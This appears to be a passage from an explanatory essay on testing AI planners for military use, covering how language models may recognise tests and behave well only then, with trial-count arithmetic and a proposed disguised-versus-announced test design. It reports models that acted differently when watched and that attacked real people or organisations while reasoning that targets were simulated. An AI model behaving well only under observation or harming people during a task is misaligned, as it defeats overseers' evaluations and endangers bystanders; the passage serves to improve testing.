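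Such behaviour would greatly weaken the evidence from fielding tests, where 3,000 clean trials were enough to put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, a model would recognise 96% of the trials as tests and behave perfectly in all of them. Only the other 120 trials would then be evidence of how it behaves in combat, and the upper limit on its failure rate would be 3 ÷ 120, or 2.5%. Obtaining 3,000 informative trials would take 75,000 flights, or more than ten years at 20 a day. The AISI figure does not show that any model behaves this way, but the trials alone could not rule it out.

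Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real events as a test, as the Claude models did when they attacked real organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar incident in AISI's own testing, in which the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends counting bad behaviour in a test as evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Military testers could adopt the same rule and record a failure if an AI planner orders a strike on a simulated aid convoy, even if it writes in its log that nothing is real.

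AISI tested general-purpose language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about testing and can reason about their own situation. The results are not evidence about narrow target-recognition software, which only labels images "tank" or "lorry". If that software performs differently on a test range than in the field, testers can find out by varying the ground, the weather and the vehicles. That may not be enough for a language model, which might recognise a test from the wording of its orders or from a scenario that is too neat.

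Testers could run the planner through the same scenario with and without signs that it is a test. One version could look like ordinary work, with real message formats and old sensor data, and the other could be announced as an evaluation. About 30 runs of each would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as 7% versus 34%. Detecting a difference between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 5 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs of each, which is feasible for software on a server but not for drones that have to fly. The comparison would work only if the model could not recognise the disguised version as a test.
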